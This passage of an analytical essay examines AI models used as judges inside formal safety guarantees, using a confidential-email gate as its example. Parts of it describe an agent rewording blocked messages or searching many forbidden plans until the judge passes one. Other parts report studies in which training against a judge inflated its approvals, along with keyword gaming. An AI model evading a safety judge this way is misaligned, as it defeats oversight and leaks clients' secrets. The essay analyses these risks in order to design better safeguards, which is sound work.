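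Human labels may be more useful for estimating the share directly. When Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on users' votes about chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, though one was on an easier set of questions. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, their formula implies that the judge must be right at least 85% of the time when half the cases are positive, and about 98% of the time when only 2% are.

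### One correct answer and consistent answers

A judge's accuracy on single tries can overstate how consistently it is right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to answer a whole family correctly and consistently over repeated tries.

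Some of this drop comes from multiplication, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The drop still matters for the email company, because its rule requires a correct verdict on every confidential message.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already failed. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so an email judge that only reads text should do better, but a network that detects stop signs might not. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

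### When the agent searches for a pass

All these calculations take for granted that the agent's messages do not depend on the judge's mistakes. An agent that plans ahead can break this assumption. Suppose it considers 100 plans that the rule forbids, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 plans, the chance that the judge wrongly passes at least one is 95%. The judge's error rate hasn't changed, but the agent carries out a plan only if it passes, so searching through more plans makes it more likely to find one that the judge passes by mistake.

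Even without intending to deceive, the agent may rewrite a blocked message and try again in order to finish its task. If it tries up to ten versions of each of the 200 confidential messages, and the verdicts are independent, the expected number of leaks rises from 2 to 19. A judge that blocks every rewording of a secret it has recognised would prevent most of these leaks, as would a gate that sends a message to a person after the first block.

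Goodhart's law, the reason Dalrymple and colleagues give for distrusting proxies, applies directly to J. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it eventually gains nothing by optimising further. The email rule can be satisfied completely, since a message either passes or doesn't. But an agent whose task requires it to send a forbidden message can still gain by searching for a wording that passes.

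Training can make the search much more effective. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, which is good evidence that training against the judge had caused it to widen.

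Those figures come from an unfavourable setting, because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy allows a larger gap. When the model reasoned step by step and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose in three of five training runs. All the models were much weaker than today's best.

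Selection had a similar effect without training. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let the judge choose among them. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single candidate, but the gap between the judge's approval rate and the pass rate grew from 20 points to 59.

The judge can also reward wording that adds no content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which a program for improving prompts discovered that certain keywords earned higher scores. It began wrapping every explanation in standard phrases full of them, which raised the score but added nothing to the explanations. An email agent could similarly learn that messages pass more often if they begin "As already announced".

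Zhou found that a judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. A judge that was told to recompute the answer, but did not have to commit to its answer first, accepted 72%. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, so it cannot be applied directly to a vague term like "confidential". The company could have the judge list the secrets in a client's file before it reads the agent's message, but Zhou did not test anything like this.

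### Abstention

An obvious remedy is to let the judge abstain, so that a person decides the doubtful cases. How much this helps depends on whether the judge abstains on the cases it would get wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, give limits for a system that translates English instructions into temporal logic and may withhold a translation. Let e be the translator's error rate and α the highest share of instructions that may lead to an accepted but wrong formula. If the system could rank every correct translation above every wrong one, it could accept a share of

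min(1, 1 − e + α)

A system that ranks its translations no better than chance can accept only a fraction α/e of them, where e is its error rate and α is the limit on the share of all translations that are both wrong and accepted. With an error rate of 10% and a limit of 1%, it can accept 10% of translations, while a system that ranks every correct translation above every wrong one can accept 91%. The chance-level system stays within the limit by leaving the other 90% to people.

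Wang and colleagues rank translations in two ways. One model translates each formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction several times and checks how often the formulas are equivalent. If the translator makes the same mistake every time and the comparison misses it, the wrong formula would still look reliable.

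People also make mistakes, especially when they have hundreds of messages to read. If the judge refers 500 messages to staff who miss one secret in ten, the count of leaks should include the secrets they miss.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's rough scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. It requires calibration cases, for which people already know the right answer. Let s(x, y) be a score that is higher the worse answer y seems to fit case x. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the method works as follows:

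1. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each calibration case.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration messages and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. For a new message, the correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so it falls within the first 990 at least 99% of the time. The gate can send a message if the set contains only "not confidential" and hold it otherwise.

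The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The method needs no other assumption about the messages and none about the judge's quality. A bad judge produces more sets that contain both answers, so more messages are held.

But the 99% is an average over all messages. In the company's 10,000 messages, a 1% error rate allows 100 mistakes, and all of them could be among the 200 confidential messages. The company would then miss half of them while staying within the guarantee. To avoid this, it has to calibrate on confidential messages alone, which brings back the problem of finding enough of them.

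Wang and colleagues use a related method, conformal risk control, that limits the share of all cases in which the system accepts a wrong answer. Their system picks the most permissive threshold τ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the share of calibration cases that are both accepted and wrong. Even if R is zero, α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To certify a limit of two leaks in 10,000 messages, the company would need at least 4,999 calibration messages and no accepted error among them. With fewer, the system abstains on everything. The promise is also about the average over many possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky set may exceed the limit.

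Exchangeability fails when the agent rewrites a message repeatedly until the judge passes it, because the calibration messages were not chosen for their effect on the judge. It also fails when a new kind of client appears. Wang and colleagues try to reduce this second problem by screening out instructions that look unlike the calibration set, but such a screen would not stop an agent that makes a forbidden message look ordinary. The guarantee also depends on the labels in the calibration set, so any dispute over what "confidential" means extends to the guarantee.

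### Voting

Several judges can vote on each message. Suppose three judges each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, just as a single judge would be, and the company has paid for two extra judges that don't reduce errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining models in this way to detect malicious inputs, provided the models fail independently.

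Recent measurements put real judges much closer to the second case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better one. Their average accuracy was 92%. Three independent judges this good would have a majority accuracy of about 98%, but the actual figure was 93.3%. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

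k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, which is worse than the judges' average of 71%.

Leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the first set of pairs, this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges because the small models were wrong so often.

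More judges do not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size with errors this strongly correlated could not exceed about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which those people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

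The email gate could instead send a message only if all three judges pass it. If the judges erred independently at the original rates, a secret would get through one time in a million, and false blocks would rise from 49 to about 146. But when Zhou applied this rule to his trained model's answers, a panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. When he trained a model against all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers.

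Checks that work in different ways should share fewer errors. Dalrymple and colleagues mention cars that detect objects by laser, camera and radar. The email company could combine its judge with an ordinary program that searches each message for names and figures from client files. That program would catch a client's name whatever the message's tone or keywords. But the secrets the judge misses may well be subtle paraphrases, which the program would also miss.

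## What a guarantee means when a network decides its terms

The email company can prove that its gate never sends an unapproved message that the judge J classifies as confidential, and it can estimate how often J is wrong. Only the first of these is a proof, and a short argument suggests that it is empty:

1. The proof covers the messages that J classifies as confidential.
2. The company cares about the messages that are confidential in the sense its people give the word.
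3. Nobody has proved any connection between the two.
4. So the proof tells the company nothing about what it cares about.

### Is the guarantee empty?

Premise 1 is correct. The gate's proof holds for any judge, including one that tosses a coin.

Premise 2 is mostly correct. A client's contract might require only that a named model screens every message, just as a building contract might require an inspection by a certified firm. The parties would then care about the model's verdict itself. The company also hasn't fully settled what it means by "confidential", since nobody has decided whether the word covers a statistical model fitted to client files.

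Premise 3 is also true, but the missing connection is smaller than it seems. Like the stricter proxies described at the start, J can wrongly flag harmless messages, as long as it misses no secrets.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, relies on the same idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model of the world can be accurate without being exact, for instance if it implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Ammann suggests guaranteeing that a virus will not infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone. No comparable fact connects J's verdicts to confidentiality, so the company has to rely on tests.

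The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that an unproved connection is worthless. Even sceptics of formal guarantees don't go that far. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson still wants engineers to use such tools. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

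Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticises, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. Another commenter answered that one can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. By the same reasoning, one can prove how the email gate behaves, but not that no client ever suffers.

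The two sides agree more about language than about machines. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can misinform when shown out of context, so "misinformation" may have no easy definition. Ammann thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of a safe chatbot. Neither discusses in detail what a guarantee means when a network replaces the missing definition.

### The verdict as a definition

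On the constitutive reading, "confidential" in the specification means whatever J judges to be confidential. The guarantee is then exact, because the proof covers everything the term applies to. People often define terms this way. For example, a fund that defines "rich" as having more than $10 million cannot be wrong about who is rich under its own rules.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a regulator could give such a definition authority by publishing an official specification network, or that an inspection body such as Germany's TÜV could supply one when it certifies products. Every car maker would then have to verify its driving network against the same stop-sign detector, so none could pass by choosing a lenient one.

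An official network would define its term, so it could not be wrong about it. Until 2019, the kilogram was similarly defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so the cylinder could not have the wrong mass. Xie and colleagues don't seem to think of their networks as official. They call them proxies and advise training them on separate data to avoid systematic errors.

Official status would have some value of its own. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) borrows an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which the queen tires of a dispute over Britain's electoral system and settles it herself. Even if she chooses correctly, citizens can object that the decision was theirs to make. Clients might similarly accept a regulator's definition of "confidential" more readily than one the company chose.

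But a regulator can review only some of a network's verdicts before approving it, and the network can give a verdict on any input. It will classify the fitted statistical model even if nobody at the regulator has ever considered one. Hart warned in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that freezing the meaning of a term settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". An official network would settle a very large number of cases this way.

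A network that classifies everything as safe is a harder test for the constitutive reading. If J returns "not confidential" for every message, no message can break the rule as written with J. The guarantee then holds exactly, even if the agent emails a client's bank details to a stranger.

A defender could answer that this definition is useless rather than false. Scientists replaced the metal cylinder partly because its mass and those of its copies had drifted apart by about 50 micrograms in a century. The cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, but it had become a poor standard. This answer is fair, but to explain why the definition of "confidential" is useless, the defender has to point to messages such as the one with the bank details, which people consider confidential whatever J returns, so we still need the ordinary meaning to choose the network.

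Updating J causes a different problem. Suppose that on Monday J holds a message containing "they will beat last year", and on Tuesday a new version of J passes it. On the constitutive reading, neither version made a mistake, so the rule itself must have changed, even though the formula, the prompt and the proof are the same. The gate's proof works for every judge, so rechecking it would not reveal the change.

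Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice of model matters by having six language models apply short written principles to pairs of chatbot answers. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time. Agreement within a single model was only 81%, so a change of model explains less than half of the disagreement. Language models had generated the principles, many of which were vague. Clifford and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate a set of written principles together with the system that applies them. An exact guarantee would therefore have to name the model, its version and its prompt.

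A company that uses a supplier's model over the internet may not be able to confirm which version it is using. Dickson notes that people who receive a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are using. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware.

### The verdict as evidence

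On the evidential reading, "confidential" keeps its ordinary meaning, and J's verdict is fallible evidence of whether the word applies. A network that labels everything safe is therefore wrong. If an update replaces J, the company has to test the new network. The guarantee combines a proof that the gate follows J's verdicts with an estimate of how many secrets J misses.

Dickson objects to calling estimates guarantees, because an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Ammann considers this a false choice, because a proof can also establish a limit on a probability, for example that part of a machine has at most a 1% chance of overheating. That is true, but nobody has proved a limit on J's error rate. The company estimated that rate from a sample of messages, and combining the estimate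 with a proof doesn't make it a guarantee.

On the evidential reading of a guarantee, monitoring a system while it runs checks the part that nobody has proved. One commenter on Ammann's post argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that assumes the proof covers everything.

Unforeseen cases are harder. Suppose the agent tries to send a supplier the fitted statistical model, and J returns "not confidential". If neither past usage nor the company's intentions settle whether the word applies, the verdict is not evidence of anything. It can't be an error, so the estimated error rate covers only the cases that the word's meaning settles.

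To find out which cases those are, the company could use a measure from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask each person whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A person who answers yes and then no scores 1, one who answers no and then yes scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement about the case is

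d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

d is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 when the average is 0.5. It can be divided into individual indecision and disagreement between people. Suppose four lawyers consider the statistical model. If all four think that the rule neither permits nor prohibits sending it, d is 1 and comes entirely from indecision. If two are sure that the rule permits it and two are sure that it doesn't, d is also 1 but comes entirely from disagreement. The first result suggests that the rule needs a new clause, and the second suggests that somebody has to choose between two readings.

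Language models can act as the raters, which makes the measure inexpensive. Dong and colleagues found that the simulated scores matched human disagreement fairly well, but they tested this in only one subject area. Even when the score is high, there may still be a right answer, since informed people can disagree about a fact.

The gate has to either send or hold the statistical model, whatever d is. The evidential reading does not help decide which, because under that reading every verdict is a report of something already settled.

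### Final but not infallible

Hart addressed a similar problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, answering sceptics who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He compared a court to the scorer in a game. At first the players keep score themselves and mostly agree. Once they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own opinions no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

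People could also play a game whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. Hart called this "scorer's discretion" and considered it a different game. Its scorer could never be wrong, because there would be no other standard for the score. Under the constitutive reading, the email rule is a game of this kind, with J as the scorer.

Hart noticed that a player's statement of the score means different things in the two games. In ordinary cricket, the player is applying the scoring rule, though unofficially. In scorer's discretion, the player can only be predicting the scorer's decision. We can test how a company understands its rule in the same way, by looking at how colleagues react when an employee calls a message confidential and J disagrees. They may think she could be right, or they may treat her remark as a failed prediction of J's output.

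Hart's distinction suggests an appealable reading, on which J's verdict binds for now but people can challenge and correct it. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains how a ruling can be both binding and open to correction. When a judge finds someone guilty, the finding settles the dispute and makes that person legally guilty. The judge also claims that the finding is correct and gives reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal. A false finding stays in force until a higher court overturns it.

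The email system can work the same way. Let R(m) be the current ruling on message m. If a review panel has ruled on the message, R(m) is the panel's ruling, and otherwise it is J(m). The gate enforces

G((send(m) ∧ R(m)) → approved(m))

The gate's proof still applies because it holds for any source of verdicts. The word "confidential" no longer appears in the formula. It keeps its ordinary meaning, which the panel uses to decide whether a ruling is correct.

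This handles all three test cases better. The panel would soon overturn the verdicts of a network that calls everything safe. An overnight update would change J but leave the panel's past rulings in force. For the statistical model, the panel would have to decide something that nothing earlier had settled, but its decision need not be arbitrary. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. Reasons constrain discretion, so the panel's ruling can be well or badly reasoned even if no earlier fact made it correct.

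However, appeals are unlikely to reveal the secrets that J lets through. Someone who wants to send a held message will complain, but nobody notices a secret that has passed. To find these secrets, the company would have to appoint people to regularly read a sample of the messages that J has passed. Even then, a successful appeal protects only later messages, since the company cannot recall the one it sent.

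The panel also needs the power to change the formula. Lenta and Beck discuss a puzzle by Colin Radford in which a ball hits a batsman's leg and a fielder catches it. If the ball touched the bat first, the batsman is out "caught", and if it didn't, he is out "leg before wicket". The umpire is certain that one of these happened but doesn't know which. The laws of cricket require certainty about which one, so the batsman stays in.

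The same could happen with a rule under which a message is confidential if it contains a client's unpublished figures or figures from a supplier's sealed bid. J may judge with confidence that a number comes from one of these sources but be unable to verify either, so it returns "neither" (neither verified nor refuted) for each. In the logic that Allen and colleagues use, joining these two verdicts with "or" gives "neither" again, and a gate that sends unless the rule is refuted would send the message. J's two verdicts are not mistaken, but the rule's author did not think of this case.

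Hart also held that players can tolerate an occasional wrong ruling, but if they accept wrong rulings all the time, they are playing scorer's discretion instead of the original game. The company would reach that point if it kept using J after the panel had overturned a large share of J's verdicts. It could also reach it unnoticed, if staff stopped reading the samples and nobody appealed.

### Every proof depends on someone's reading

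The best defence of judged predicates is that every formal system depends on somebody's interpretation of its atoms. The approval log records that a manager clicked a button, but the click may have been an accident. A proof that two trains never share a stretch of track relies on sensors to locate the trains. The 1986 citizenship program relied on what its users typed. If an unproved connection between the atoms and the world made a guarantee empty, all these guarantees would be empty, and railway engineers would gain nothing from their proofs.

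This defeats the emptiness argument as it stands, but it doesn't make all readings equally good. Engineers know how a track sensor works and fails, and they agree on what it means for a train to be on the track. J is much harder to understand, and people disagree about some of the cases it has to decide.

The usual reply is that people who interpret vague terms are constrained by reasons, precedent and appeal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how this works in common-law courts such as those of the United States. Judges look for patterns in earlier cases, and precedent sometimes obliges them to follow decisions they disagree with. They also give reasons, which guide later judges. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) adds that precedents develop one case at a time, which leaves room for review and correction. A model, by contrast, can repeat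 the same choice across millions of interactions as soon as a company deploys it.

These advantages come mostly from the institution. An employee who stamps emails "confidential" without giving reasons, consulting earlier decisions or allowing appeals has none of these advantages. The more useful question is how much of that structure a company can build around a model.

### Reasons, precedent and appeal for a model

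A language model can easily give reasons for either answer. When Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing the trampoline was "landscaping," it said yes without qualification and gave a tidy explanation, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that other prompts produced the opposite answer.

Hart accepted that judges may decide by intuition rather than from the reasons they state, as long as they justify the decision by rules they were already disposed to follow. The company can test J for such a disposition. If J holds a message "because the client has not published these results", the company can resubmit the message with a note that the results came out yesterday. If J still holds it and gives a different reason, the first reason was probably not guiding its verdicts.

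The company can add the panel's past rulings to J's prompt as precedents. It should then check whether J follows rulings that contradict its earlier verdicts, because a ruling that matches the verdict J would have given anyway shows little about whether J follows precedent.

Each ruling added to the prompt also changes the judge, so an error rate measured beforehand may no longer hold. The company could add rulings in batches and repeat its test after each batch.

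Training on people's decisions may help. Buyl and colleagues studied how people and models weigh conflicting principles, such as being accurate and reducing a patient's anxiety. After training on human preferences, reward models, which score answers, weighed the principles much as people did. The language models that developers then trained with those scores didn't reliably do the same. The result is mildly encouraging for the email company, whose J also judges text rather than writing it, but the models studied date from 2025 or earlier.

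Appeals have to be decided outside the model. A second model could review appeals first, but it would probably share many of J's errors. Hart pointed out that appeals must end somewhere, with fallible people whose mistakes no further rule will correct. A model does have one advantage over a court system, because when the panel corrects a ruling, the company can apply the correction everywhere at once.

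### Wording an accurate guarantee

An accurate guarantee for the email company has to keep what it has proved apart from what it has measured and what it promises to do. It could read as follows, with invented version numbers, dates and test results:

1. Gate program 12 never sends a message to an outside party while the current ruling on that message is "confidential", unless a manager has approved it. The company has proved this on the assumption that the agent has no other route to the mail server and cannot change a message after the ruling.
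2. The current ruling is the stored verdict of model J, version 3.2, with prompt 7 and the file of precedents dated 1 September 2026, unless the review panel has replaced it. J runs on the company's own servers. It receives the message, its attachments, the recipient's name and a list of what the client has published, and nothing else.
3. In October 2026, the company tested J on 3,000 messages that three lawyers had independently classified as confidential. The company drew them at random from the unapproved messages that its agent wrote to outside parties between January and September 2026. J passed none of them. At 95% confidence, J misses at most 0.1% of such messages. If 2% of unapproved messages are confidential, the chance of at least one leak in 10,000 unapproved messages could be as high as 18%.
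4. This estimate does not cover messages on which the lawyers disagreed, new kinds of client or data, or an agent that rewords messages until J passes them. After holding a message, the gate therefore sends everything else that the agent writes for the same task to a manager.
5. Any employee or client may appeal against a ruling. Held messages stay held in the meantime. A panel of two lawyers and a manager answers within two working days and gives written reasons, and its ruling replaces J's. Each week, two employees read 200 randomly chosen messages that J has passed, and refer any doubtful ones to the panel.
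6. The estimate lapses whenever the company changes the model, the prompt, the file of precedents or the information J receives. Until the company has repeated the test, a manager must approve every message to an outside party.
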